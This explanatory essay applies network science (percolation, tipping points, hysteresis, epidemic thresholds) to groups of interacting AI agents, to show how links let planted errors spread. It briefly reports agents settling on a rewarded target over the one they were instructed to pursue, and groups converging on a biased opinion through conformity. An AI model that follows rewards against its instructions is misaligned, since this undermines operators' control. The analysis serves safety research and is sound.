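# Network structure and sudden shifts in the behaviour of interacting AI agents

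## Networks of agents and what counts as a sudden shift

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that receives messages and acts on them. Companies and researchers run these agents in groups. For example, one agent may write code while another reviews it, several may debate an answer, or thousands may post on a shared platform. A group's topology is the pattern of links that determines which agents can influence which others. Topology can decide what the group does, and the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists sudden shifts caused by small changes in these links as one of the dangers of such groups.

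*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) reports a small experiment on how added links affect the spread of an error. The researchers placed six copies of the language model grok-4.3 on a ring, so that each heard from two neighbours. They planted a false answer to an invented two-choice question in one agent and let that agent report it. They then repeated this with four links per agent, and with five, where every agent heard every other. The average number of agents that took the false answer directly from the first one rose from 0.67 on the ring to 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. In 12 of the 36 tasks, the researchers let the error spread as far as it would. It reached 20% of the other five agents on the ring and 33% with either four or five links each.

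The spread levelled off because few agents could accept the false report. Each agent also had a private source with a stated reliability, and the false report carried a reliability of 0.80. The agents followed these figures in all 420 decisions, so only the two with weaker private sources (0.74 and 0.78) could accept the error. Averaged over the choice of starting agent, that is a third of the other five agents, and four links per agent were enough to reach them all. Adding links increased the spread up to that limit, without a sudden jump.

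Other groups do jump, and saying when takes some vocabulary from network science.

### Nodes, links and common patterns

A network consists of nodes, here the agents, and the links between them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of errors in agent teams, defines a link as running from one agent to another if the first agent's output enters the text that the second reads before writing. This definition fits most agent software. Such a link is directed, because influence flows one way. Two agents that read each other's output have an undirected link.

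An agent's degree is the number of its links. When links are directed, each agent has two degrees, the number of agents it reads and the number that read it. A network of N agents with L undirected links has a mean degree of 2L/N. The degree distribution gives the share of agents with each degree. A hub is an agent with far more links than most. The path length between two agents is the smallest number of links a message must cross to get from one to the other.

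Clustering measures how often an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other. *The structure and function of complex networks* defines it as three times the number of triangles, divided by the number of connected triples (one agent together with two of its contacts). If three agents all talk to one another and one of them also talks to two outsiders, the network has one triangle and eight connected triples, so its clustering is 3/8. In a highly clustered network, an agent tends to hear the same claim from several contacts. When clustering is low, more links lead to agents that have not yet heard the claim.

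A few network patterns recur. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics of Agents* that Mixture-of-Agents is a complete network, because every agent reads all the answers from the previous round. They also note that self-consistency methods have no links between agents, since each agent sees only its own earlier answer. When agents choose their own contacts, hubs can form without anyone planning them, as in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026). The path lengths below are for 100 agents.

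| Network | Pattern | Path length | Clustering | Agent system that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Two neighbours each | Up to 50 | 0 | Debate in which each agent reads two others |
| Chain | A ring cut open | Up to 99 | 0 | Pipeline of planner, coder and tester |
| Star | One hub linked to all the rest | At most 2 | 0 | Coordinator with subordinate agents |
| Complete | Every pair linked | 1 | 1 | Mixture-of-Agents |
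| Random, mean degree 4 | Every pair has the same chance of a link | Typically 3 to 4 | About 0.04 | Agents with contacts assigned by lot |
| Heavy-tailed | Many agents with few links, a few hubs | Usually short | Varies | Open platform where agents choose whom to follow |

The last two can have the same mean degree and behave very differently. Newman describes an experiment on a map of the Internet with about 6,000 nodes and a heavy-tailed degree distribution. Removing nodes at random hardly lengthened the paths between the remaining nodes, but removing the best-connected few percent destroyed nearly all communication.

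### Outcomes and the quantities that move them

Calling a shift sudden requires naming two quantities. The first is the collective outcome, a single number for the whole group. Baumann and Starnini (*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, 2026) use the share of agents that pass on a post. Other researchers use the share that believe a claim, or the margin between two opinions. The second quantity is what the experimenter varies, such as the mean degree, the seed fraction (the share of agents that hold the claim at the start), or the position of one agent. In the network of *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, false claims spread faster and further when they started at central agents, and often stayed contained when they started at the edge.

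Physicists call the first quantity the order parameter and the second the control parameter. A tipping point is a value of the control parameter at which the order parameter changes abruptly.

### Four meanings of "sudden"

One equation is enough to show most of the differences. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 language-model agents on a complete network, showed one agent at a time the opinions of all the others, and asked it to choose between opinions A and B. Let m be the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B. The chance that an agent chose A fitted the formula ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1], where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own leaning towards A. A large population then settles where

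m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Suppose first that the agents have no leaning, so h = 0. For β up to 1, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. At β = 1.01 the population settles at a split of about 59 to 41, at 1.1 it is 75 to 25, and at 1.5 it is 93 to 7. The majority grows very steeply just past the threshold, but the transition is continuous because the split starts out even and passes through every intermediate value as β increases.

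With β fixed at 1.5 and most agents starting on B, the share holding A rises gradually to 21% as h increases slowly from a negative value. At h = 0.138, the mostly-B state disappears and the share jumps to 96%. The transition is discontinuous because no value of h gives a stable population in which between 21% and 79% of agents hold A.

When h is lowered again, the population stays with A until h falls to −0.138, below the value at which it jumped to A. Between those two values both states are stable, and the population's state depends on its history. This dependence is called hysteresis. It is probably the most important of the distinctions for anyone running agents, because removing the cause of a shift may not reverse it. Jumps and hysteresis usually occur together, but random fluctuations can eventually move a finite population from one state to the other, so a slow enough sweep of h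 may show little or no gap between the two switching points.

The fourth case is the smooth crossover. Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system can have a sharp transition. In a group of 20 or 50 agents, chance variation makes the average over many runs change smoothly around the point where a larger group would have a threshold. The cases cannot be told apart in very small groups. For example, if one of six agents is the source of an error, the share of the other five that adopts it can change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

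### Telling them apart

The easiest way to check for a sudden shift is to repeat the same run many times and look at every result. Near a jump, the results fall into two clusters with little between them, a split that neither an average nor a single run would reveal. De Marzo and colleagues found this with the model Gemma 3 27B and a pair of opinions about gender. When the agents started evenly divided, they always converged on the first opinion. When 70% of them began with the second, some runs ended near unanimity for one side and some for the other. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 20 agents that were instructed to aim for one target but rewarded for a different one. All of them settled on the instructed target when the instruction was stronger, and they ended close to the rewarded one when the reward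 was much stronger. When the two were about equal, either outcome could occur. El and colleagues ran each of their groups four times with the same agents, question and links, and often got different kinds of outcome.

Two clusters of outcomes at one system size do not prove a true jump, however, because the gap between them has to persist as the system grows. *Explosive phenomena in complex networks* (D'Souza, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2019) reviews a case where simulations were misleading on this point. In 2009 researchers grew networks by drawing two candidate links at a time and keeping the one that would join the smaller pieces. In simulations with up to about 60 million nodes, the largest connected part seemed to leap from almost nothing to half the network. Two years later a mathematical proof showed that the transition is continuous. The two clusters do merge as the network grows,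 but extremely slowly. In a close relative of this process, a network of 10¹⁸ nodes would still show a jump of about 10% of its size when a single link is added. The proof therefore gives little reassurance to an operator with ten thousand agents, because the damage depends on what happens at that size. The infinite limit matters mainly for extrapolating from small tests to large deployments.

A smooth change can also be mistaken for a sudden one. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) arranged agents on square grids of 100 to about 1,200, where each agent saw the yes-or-no answers of its four neighbours and gave its own. De Nobili varied the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random as it rises. Fluctuations in the group's agreement peaked at a certain temperature, and the peak grew with the grid, which is the textbook sign of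 a transition and stronger evidence than a peak at a single grid size. For one model, the rate of growth matched that of the standard physical model of a magnet. In the logs, however, this model's agents barely reacted to their neighbours. They preferred one of the two answers, and the preference faded as the temperature rose. De Nobili concludes that all three models tested show smooth crossovers driven by their own bias.

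A change that gets sharper as the group grows can still wrongly suggest a sudden shift if the outcome is reduced to yes or no. For example, if agents with no links each choose A with probability 0.45, A wins a majority 37% of the time among 11 agents but less than 0.1% of the time among 1,001. As the group grows, the chance of a majority for A approaches a step where each agent's probability of choosing A is 0.5. The share choosing A still changes smoothly with that probability, so it is the safer measure.

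Hysteresis needs a different test, in which researchers raise the pressure, lower it again, and compare the two paths. De Marzo and colleagues did this with stubborn agents that never change their opinion. In the gender case, adding 35 of them to 50 ordinary agents shifted the group's opinion, and the shift persisted after the stubborn agents were removed. When the same model was tested on renewable against non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after the researchers had added and removed 225 stubborn agents.

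In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) ran the up-and-down test on 30 agents that could gain or lose a belief about tomorrow's weather. Once nearly all the agents believed the claim, they kept believing it after the permanent believers were removed. The gap between the upward and downward paths was widest for implausible claims, and with a second model it disappeared for plausible ones. A gap also appears when the test moves to the next step before the group has settled, so the more convincing evidence in both studies is that the new state persists after the pressure is removed.

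### Was it the links?

Most of these experiments varied something other than topology, such as a bias, a temperature or the number of stubborn agents. Attributing a shift to the links requires changing only the links, which is harder than it seems.

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their added links changed degree, path length, clustering and the number of exposures at the same time. The share of exposed neighbours that accepted the error helps to separate these changes. It was one third on all three networks, so the first-round increase came from more agents hearing the error, not from each one being easier to persuade. The increase also depended on every link carrying a full message. If each sender's total output had been fixed, adding links would have left less for each neighbour.

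Extra links can also change how the agents behave. Baumann and Starnini found that an agent with a given fraction of sharing contacts responds differently depending on how many contacts it has, so going from four contacts to forty in effect changes the agent as well as the topology. Group size can also affect how agents respond. Earlier work had found that agents shown all their peers' opinions reach consensus only below a critical group size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces that limit to how the agents perceive the list of opinions, because their pull towards the majority weakens as the list grows. This threshold is in the agents' response, so a group of the same size with shorter lists might not have it.

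Simulated agents with fixed rules avoid the problem but are less realistic. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports a discontinuous transition in a cooperation game when interaction moves from pairs to groups of three, with the agents' strategy rules held fixed. However, the group conditions also add a majority rule that the pairwise baseline lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who interacts with whom.

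*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) compares several networks of language-model agents playing a game in which they must agree on a name. For three of four models, agents agreed fastest on the complete network and slowest on a random network in which every agent had the same number of partners. This is a difference in speed, and the complete network also gives each agent more partners.

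Banerjee and Moghaddas ran a cleaner test by rewiring a network at constant mean degree. They kept the same agents and the same number of links, and moved only the ends of the links, from a ring where near neighbours are linked to each other (clustering 0.60) to an almost random network (0.20). For a claim near the edge of acceptance, the average final share of believers fell from 67% to 43%. The arrangement of the links therefore caused the fall, but the experiment does not show which feature of the arrangement was responsible, because rewiring a ring shortens its paths and also breaks up its triangles.

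## When scattered links join into one connected network

Each ring, grid and complete network in these experiments was connected, so a message could in principle travel from any agent to any other. Large populations need not be connected; agents on an open platform may form thousands of separate groups, and one company's agents may have no contact with another's. Percolation theory describes how such groups merge as a network gains links, and how a network splits as it loses links or nodes.

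A component is a set of agents that can all reach one another along links. It is a giant component if it holds a fixed share of all agents however large the network grows.

### How the giant component appears

If 100,000 agents start with no links, and links then form one at a time between randomly chosen pairs, large components grow fastest. This is because the chance that a new link joins two components is roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. D'Souza and Nagler (2015) compare this to gravity in *Explosive Percolation*.

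A short calculation gives the size of the giant component. Let c be the mean degree, N the number of agents and S the share of agents in the giant component. Pick one agent. The chance that it has a link to any particular other agent is about c/N, and the chance that this other agent is also in the giant component is S. Each of the others therefore connects the chosen agent to the giant component with probability cS/N. The chosen agent stays outside only if all of them fail to do so, which has probability (1 − cS/N)^N. For large N this is exp(−cS). The share of agents outside is also 1 − S, so

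S = 1 − exp(−cS).

Newman, Strogatz and Watts derive the same equation by a more general method in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*. S = 0 always solves the equation. For small S the right-hand side is close to cS, so a second solution appears only when c is above 1. We can find it by starting with S = 1 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. With c = 1.1 this gives 0.667, then 0.520, and eventually 0.176.

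| Links among 100,000 agents | Mean degree | Agents in the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 0.9 | A few hundred |
| 55,000 | 1.1 | About 17,600 |
| 60,000 | 1.2 | About 31,400 |
| 75,000 | 1.5 | About 58,300 |
| 100,000 | 2 | About 79,700 |
| 200,000 | 4 | About 98,000 |

The threshold is at 50,000 links, one for every two agents, and the transition there is continuous but steep. In *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, Riordan and Warnke (2011) give the slope just past the threshold as 4, so each new link adds about four agents to the giant component. Increasing the number of links from 45,000 to 55,000 therefore makes the largest component dozens of times bigger, although the mean degree hardly changes.

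Fewer links are enough when the agents already work in connected teams. Suppose the 100,000 agents form 1,000 teams of 100, with no links between teams at first. The same equation applies with teams in place of agents, so the threshold is 500 links between randomly chosen teams. With 750 such links, one component contains about 58% of the teams, and therefore about 58,000 agents. This is probably the more realistic way for deployed agents to form a giant component, since developers usually connect a team on purpose and may not track links to other teams.

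Newman and colleagues show that when links are one-way, a giant component appears once the average product of an agent's incoming and outgoing links exceeds the average number of incoming links. If the two numbers are unrelated, the threshold is an average of one incoming link per agent. The threshold is lower if agents that read many others are also read by many, and a giant component never appears if every agent either only reads or only writes.

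One-way links also make reach unequal. With 110,000 such links placed at random among 100,000 agents, about 17.6% of agents can each reach a large part of the network, and about 17.6% can each receive messages from a large part of it. Only about 3% belong to both groups, and these agents can all reach one another.

### Random losses and the loss of hubs

In the networks so far, every pair of agents has the same chance of a link, so most agents have similar degrees. A more general condition covers networks with hubs. Choose a link at random and follow it to the agent at its end. An agent with ten links is ten times as likely to be there as an agent with one. Agents reached in this way therefore have an average degree of ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. One of those links is the one just followed. The path keeps branching only if there is,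 on average, more than one other link to continue along, so a giant component exists when

⟨k²⟩ > 2⟨k⟩.

This is the Molloy-Reed condition, named after the mathematicians Michael Molloy and Bruce Reed. Newman and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to agents having more second neighbours than direct neighbours on average. In the random network ⟨k²⟩ is c² + c, so the condition reduces to c > 1, as before. The condition assumes links are random apart from how many each agent has. In a highly clustered network, many links lead back to agents already reached, so the threshold is usually higher.

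*Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2000) extended the condition to networks that lose nodes at random. If a share q of the agents survives, each onward link leads to a working agent with probability q, and the giant component disappears when q falls to 1/(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1). In a random network with mean degree 4, the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is 5, so the network breaks up when 75% of its agents are gone. In a heavy-tailed network, the squares of the hubs' degrees make the ratio far larger. If the share of nodes with degree k falls off as k^−α with α ≤ 3, the ratio keeps growing with the size of the network and the threshold approaches 100% loss. For the Internet, with α around 2.5, Cohen and colleagues calculated that more than 99% of nodes would have to fail.

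An invented example shows where this resilience comes from. In a network of 100,000 agents, 99,000 have two links each and 1,000 are hubs with 202 links each, and the links are otherwise placed at random. The mean degree is 4, the ratio is 103, and the network breaks up only after losing about 99% of its agents at random. The table compares this network with a random network of the same size and mean degree.

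| Agents lost | Random network: survivors in the giant component | Hub network: survivors in the giant component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% |
| 50% at random | 80% | 56% |
| 75% at random | 0% | 27% |
| 90% at random | 0% | 11% |
| The best-connected 1% | 98% | 0% |

Random losses rarely remove enough hubs to matter, because only one agent in a hundred is a hub. Removing all the hubs has two effects, which *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) treats separately. It takes the largest degrees out of ⟨k²⟩, and it deletes the links between the hubs and everyone else. In the example, the hubs hold just over half of all link ends, so each remaining agent, which started with two links, keeps about one on average. The network breaks into short chains, and the average agent is in a chain of about three agents.

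Simulations of less extreme networks show the same contrast. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási built a heavy-tailed network with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. When nodes were removed in order of degree, starting with the highest, the network broke into many isolated pieces once about 18% were gone. The Internet map mentioned earlier broke up at about 3%, and a sample of the web at 6.7%.

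Communication gets worse before a network breaks apart. Cohen and colleagues argue that close to the threshold, the distance between nodes grows with the square root of the size of the largest component, whereas in a well-connected network it grows only with the logarithm. An agent system that has lost some of its coordinators could therefore remain connected but need so many relays that messages arrive late or garbled.

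A network with a high threshold for random loss can also leave its survivors poorly connected well before it reaches that threshold. At 50% loss, the hub network in the table is less well connected than the random one, although it breaks up much later. Link, LaViolette and colleagues make this point in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* about finite networks in which many nodes have a single link. In a network resembling the Internet, they found that after half the nodes had failed at random, only about 25% of the survivors were still in the giant component, and that it was gone beyond 90% failure. The 99% figure is better read as the point where the last large fragment disappears than as a level of damage the network can withstand.

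*Scale-free networks resistant to intentional attacks* (2007), however, describes a large class of heavy-tailed networks that stay connected when their hubs are removed. If each ordinary agent in the example above has three links instead of two, and each hub has 103, the mean degree is still 4. Removing every hub then leaves about 96% of the remaining agents connected, because they have enough links among themselves. An operator worried about losing a coordinator can therefore get most of the protection from one extra link per ordinary agent.

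The same arithmetic applies to breaking a network up, for instance to stop an error from spreading. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues calculated that removing the best-connected 1% of nodes in one heavy-tailed network destroys the giant component. The network looks fragile because so few nodes have to be removed, but they include every node with more than about ten links, so shutting down only the few most conspicuous hubs may achieve little.

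However, an attacker can find the hubs without a full map of the network. In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, the share of nodes that had to be removed to break up the network fell from 100% to about 25% when the attacker could identify the most connected 1% of nodes with a probability of only 0.2. These calculations all assume that a lost node is just absent. If its work moves to other nodes or its absence stops them from working, the damage can spread further, as a later section explains.

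### Shortcuts

Links also determine how many steps a message needs to travel between agents. For a random network of N agents with mean degree c, Newman and colleagues estimate the typical path length as ln N/ln c. With a mean degree of 4, this is about eight steps for 100,000 agents and between eleven and twelve for ten million. On a ring, the path length grows in proportion to N.

In their 1998 paper *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks*, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed that moving a few links can greatly shorten the paths across a network. They began with a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to its ten nearest neighbours, where the average path was about 50 steps. They then gave each link a small probability of having one end moved to a random node. At a probability of 1%, which moves about 50 of the 5,000 links, the average path fell to roughly a fifth of its original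 length, while clustering stayed at about 97% of its original value. A single shortcut has such a large effect because it also shortens paths for the neighbours of the two nodes it joins, and for the neighbours of those neighbours.

The ring stays connected throughout this change, which distinguishes it from percolation. Shortcuts affect how soon a message arrives, but not how many nodes it can eventually reach. Path length falls smoothly as links are moved, but on a larger ring the fall begins with a smaller share of links moved. Almost every node keeps the same neighbourhood, so an operator who inspects only agents' immediate contacts would probably miss the change.

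Light rewiring of this kind could help separate the two effects that Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment mixed, at least in networks large enough to have long paths before rewiring. Their rewiring went far beyond the range in which only path length changes. The direction of the effect is not obvious, because shortcuts can hinder a behaviour that agents adopt only after several of their contacts have.

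### The dispute over explosive percolation

So far the links have been random. An operator or a platform might instead try to keep large groups apart by refusing links between them. In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether a small amount of choice could move the threshold. His question led to the process described earlier, which draws two candidate links at a time and adds only one. Under the product rule, it adds the link for which the product of the two component sizes is smaller. In an example from D'Souza and Nagler, one candidate would join components of 3 and 16 nodes (product 48) and the other would join two components of 2 nodes each (product 4), so the process adds the second.

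This delays the giant component considerably, raising the threshold from 0.5 links per node to about 0.888. For 100,000 agents, that is about 88,800 links instead of 50,000. The misleading simulations of this process appeared in *Explosive percolation in random networks* (Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer, 2009). In them, the largest component seemed to grow from at most √N nodes to at least half the network within 2N^(2/3) added links. For 100,000 agents, that is from about 300 agents to 50,000 within about 4,300 links. With purely random links, the giant component does not reach half the network until about 19,000 links after the threshold.

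Other physicists soon found signs that the transition was continuous. In 2010, one group argued that it was continuous for a related rule. Riordan and Warnke accept that conclusion but object that the argument assumes continuity at the start. Their proof establishes continuity for every rule that chooses among a fixed number of random candidates.

A jump would require a large number of medium-sized components that a few links could join, and the proof rules this out. Suppose that a fixed share of all agents is in components of about k agents each. At every step there is a fixed chance that all the candidate links have both ends among these agents, in which case the rule has to join two of the components whichever link it picks. A giant component must therefore form within a number of steps proportional to N/k. But any one component of k agents goes untouched for about N/k steps, so a fixed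 share of these components is still unmerged when the giant component appears. The same reasoning applies to components of 2k agents, 4k agents and so on. The unmerged components of all sizes cannot contain more than 100% of agents, so only a limited number of size classes can ever hold a sizeable share. Riordan and Warnke also rule out the possibility that the agents are spread thinly over components of many sizes, because the larger components would merge too early.

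Networks of realistic size can still show large jumps. D'Souza and Nagler report that under the product rule, the largest share of the network that a single link can add shrinks with network size N as N^−0.065, or by only about 14% for each tenfold increase.

True jumps are also possible under less restricted rules. Riordan and Warnke note that jumps can occur when the number of candidates grows with the network. Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues (2011) proved in *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes* that a jump occurs in a process where one end of each new link comes from a restricted set of nodes.

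*Discontinuous transition in explosive percolation via local suppression* (Cho, 2025) describes the case closest to agents that choose their own contacts. Each new link is random, but nodes near it may then move their existing links towards smaller components, much as people avoid crowds during a quarantine. On a branching network, this causes a discontinuous transition even though only about three nodes on average adjust after each new link. Simulations on a more realistic network with loops also show a jump, but the number of nodes that adjust grows without limit as the network approaches the threshold. The jump therefore does not require any node to have information about the whole network, at least until the threshold is close.

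No one seems to have shown that an agent platform grows by such a rule, but D'Souza and Nagler describe a suggestive study of the first year of Wikipedia in many languages. Most editions grew as separate clusters of articles on different topics, which then linked up within a few days. The main lesson for operators is that blocking individual links to keep groups apart can postpone the giant component for a long time, but if links keep accumulating, the eventual merger will be more abrupt than it would have been without the blocking.

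### Reach and adoption

If every agent passed on a message, it would reach everyone in the component where it started and no one else. In the network with 55,000 links, an error that starts at a random agent has a 17.6% chance of starting in the giant component, where it could reach 17,600 agents. Otherwise, it can reach only the agents in its own component, about 11 on average. Below the threshold there is no giant component, so even the most persuasive error stays within a small group. This limit applies only to errors that travel along links. Agents built on the same model, or reading the same web page, can make the same mistake without any contact.

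Above the threshold, an operator cannot predict from connectivity alone whether an error will spread, because that depends on whether agents act on what they receive. In the experiment by Niu and colleagues, every network was connected, but the false answer stopped at agents with more reliable information of their own.

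## When a single error multiplies faster than it is corrected

Whether an error spreads through a connected network depends on how readily agents adopt it, how long they keep repeating it, and how many others read their messages. The basic model of this process is simple contagion, in which one exposure can be enough for an agent to adopt the error and each exposure acts independently. Epidemiologists use the model for infectious diseases, and it suits an agent that may accept a false statement from a single message.

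### The error reproduction factor

Suppose an agent adopts the error with probability q on each exposure, and an agent holding the error sends it along each of its links an average of t times before correcting itself. While few agents hold the error, an agent with k links passes it to about qtk others. If every agent has k links, the number of new adopters is multiplied by qtk at each step, so qtk is the error reproduction factor. If this factor is below 1, an error leads to at most 1/(1 − qtk) adoptions on average, which is about 1.7 for a factor of 0.4 and 10 for a factor of 0.9. If it is above 1, the error can spread through much of the network.

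When agents have different degrees, the spectral radius ρ takes the place of k, and the factor R becomes

R = qtρ.

The spectral radius, ρ, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. One way to find it is to write a 1 next to every agent, then repeatedly replace each number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The average growth factor per step settles at ρ. On a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so every number doubles at each step and ρ = 2.

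Now take a ring of 100 agents and add one coordinator linked to all of them. Once the growth has settled, every ring agent has the same number x and the coordinator has a larger number y. A ring agent's next number is 2x + y and the coordinator's is 100x, so

ρx = 2x + y and ρy = 100x.

Combining the two gives ρ² − 2ρ = 100, so ρ = 1 + √101, or about 11.05. If qt is 0.2, the coordinator raises the error reproduction factor from 0.4 to 2.2.

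The coordinator doubles the number of links by adding 100 new ones. If those links had instead joined each ring agent to its second-nearest neighbours, every agent would have four links and the factor would be only 0.8. The factor crosses the threshold because so many links meet at one agent.

The factor can also grow with team size. For a ring of n agents with a coordinator, ρ is 1 + √(1 + n), so at qt = 0.2 the factor reaches 1 when the ring has 15 agents. A developer could test this design with ten agents, at a factor of 0.86, and then cross the threshold just by deploying a larger team.

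### Repeated adoption

Much of the coordinator's effect comes from errors that return to it. Suppose 100 agents are linked to a coordinator but not to each other, forming a star. With qt = 0.2, the coordinator passes the error to 20 agents on average, and each has a 0.2 chance of passing it back. The coordinator therefore gets an average of four returns in two steps. This is a factor of 2 per step, which equals qt times the star's spectral radius of √100 = 10. But the coordinator can only adopt the error again if it has dropped it in the meantime, and the returning messages have no effect if it remembers the correction.

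In *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) compared the two cases. When nodes can be reinfected, a hub with k links and its neighbours can sustain an infection by themselves once the spreading rate (corresponding to qt) exceeds 1/√k. For the star above, their equations give a steady state in which the coordinator holds the error 71% of the time and each other agent holds it 12.5% of the time. In a finite network, every infection eventually dies out by chance. The time this takes grows logarithmically with the network's size below the threshold, and exponentially with a power of the size above it.

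When each node can be infected only once, hubs matter much less. In simulations on networks with moderately uneven degrees, the spectral radius predicted thresholds between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on network size. The actual threshold was close to 0.31, the value predicted from the degrees alone.

For one-time infection, *Relevance of backtracking paths in epidemic spreading on networks* (2018) replaces the table of links with the non-backtracking matrix, which leaves out steps straight back along the link just used. For the ring with a coordinator, this matrix's largest eigenvalue is about 6.2, which lowers the factor from 2.2 to 1.2.

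Suppose each agent can adopt an error only once, each adopter sends one message along each of its links, and each message passes on the error with probability 0.2. On the ring alone, an error that starts at one agent reaches 1.5 agents on average, counting the first. If there is a coordinator, the error reaches it in 27% of cases and then spreads to nearly 30 agents on average. In the other 73%, the error usually stays with one or two agents. An error that starts at the coordinator reaches about 27 of the other 100 agents on average.

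Language-model agents could fit either case. An agent that keeps a correction in its context resembles a node that can be infected only once. An agent that starts each task with an empty context, or loses the correction during a long conversation, can adopt the same error again. The spectral radius therefore overstates the danger when agents remember corrections.

### Large networks and joined teams

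For one-time adoption on a random network with given degrees, the average number of onward links is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1, as in the calculation for random losses. The error can therefore spread widely when

qt > 1/(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1).

This is the same threshold as for breaking up the network, because an error that crosses each link with probability qt in effect travels on a network that keeps only that fraction of its links. The threshold is about 1% in the earlier example of 100,000 agents with 1,000 hubs, and 25% in the random network with the same mean degree of 4. The hubs that hold a network together when agents fail at random also let an error spread even when it has only a small chance of crossing each link.

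In heavy-tailed networks with a degree exponent of 3 or less, this threshold approaches zero as the network grows, just as the threshold for random losses approaches 100%. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used this to explain how computer viruses could survive for months while infecting only a tiny share of computers. In records of 814 viruses, typical lifetimes ranged from six to fourteen months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. If all nodes had similar degrees, such long survival at such low infection levels would require every virus to have a spreading rate just above the threshold.

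Without a threshold, a weak virus can persist at a low level. In a model of a heavy-tailed network with a mean degree of 6, the share of infected nodes is roughly 2exp(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate. This gives about 7% infected at a rate of 0.1, 0.25% at 0.05 and 0.003% at 0.03. If all nodes had the same degree, the threshold would be about 0.17, so the virus would die out at all three rates. Weak errors may therefore never disappear completely from a heavy-tailed network, even if they stay rare.

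The threshold is zero only in an infinite network. In a finite one, the largest hub has a limited number of links, which restores a small threshold. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, by the same two physicists, gives a formula for its size. With a degree exponent of 2.5 and 1,000 nodes, the threshold is roughly 30% of what it would be in a network with equal degrees. This falls to 14% for 10,000 nodes and 3% for a million. Just above the threshold, the infected share is also lower than in a network with equal degrees, by a factor of several hundred for 10,000 nodes. An operator of a platform with 10,000 agents who estimated the threshold from the mean degree would therefore greatly overestimate it, but crossing it would at first cause only a small, persistent level of error.

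If nodes can be infected repeatedly, the threshold vanishes in many more networks. *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013) extends the result to any network whose degree distribution falls off more slowly than an exponential.

Joining separate teams can also push a population over the threshold. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, prove that when individuals can be reinfected, a network's threshold is never higher than that of any community within it. In their example of a trimmed contact network of 369 Haslemere residents, the eight communities have thresholds between 0.20 and 0.39, but the whole network has a threshold of about 0.16. An infection with a spreading rate of 0.18 would therefore die out in each community alone but persist in the whole network. Similarly, an error could die out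 in each agent team when the teams are safety-tested separately, then persist once they are connected.

### When accuracy and safety need different networks

Removing all links between agents would stop errors from spreading, but it would also stop agents from checking their answers against those of others. Niu and colleagues ask when a network can have enough links for accuracy but few enough to contain errors.

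Their model follows one false claim that someone could check. Each agent is in one of four states:

- *Susceptible*: neither the claim nor a correction is in the agent's current text.
- *Exposed*: the agent has received the claim but has not repeated it.
- *Infectious*: the agent asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true.
- *Corrected*: the agent rejects the claim and still has the correction available.

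An exposed agent either adopts the claim or rejects it before passing it on. An infectious agent can later correct itself, and a corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses the correction. Susceptible agents can also verify the fact before the claim arrives.

These steps determine q and t. For example, if exposed agents adopt the claim two thirds of the time, and half of all agents have already verified the fact, then q is 1/3. Correcting errors twice as fast halves t. The claim dies out if qtρ is below 1 and can take hold if it is above 1. An operator can therefore offset extra links with better checking.

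Niu and colleagues measure accuracy with a simple majority vote. Each agent has one private signal and receives one from each neighbour. All signals are independent and equally likely to be right, and a fair coin breaks ties. If each signal is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 links, and so 17 signals including its own, to be right 90% of the time.

If every agent needs at least k* links to be accurate enough, the network's mean degree must be at least k*. The spectral radius of a network with two-way links is never below its mean degree, so R is at least qtk*. If qtk* is 1 or more, no network is both accurate enough and safe. If it is below 1, a network in which every agent has exactly k* links gives the lowest R, provided that such a network exists.

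Their worked example has 32 agents and t = 0.12. Only q, the chance of adopting the claim, changes between the rows.

| q | R with 16 links each | R with 31 links each | Networks that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | Any with at least 16 links per agent |
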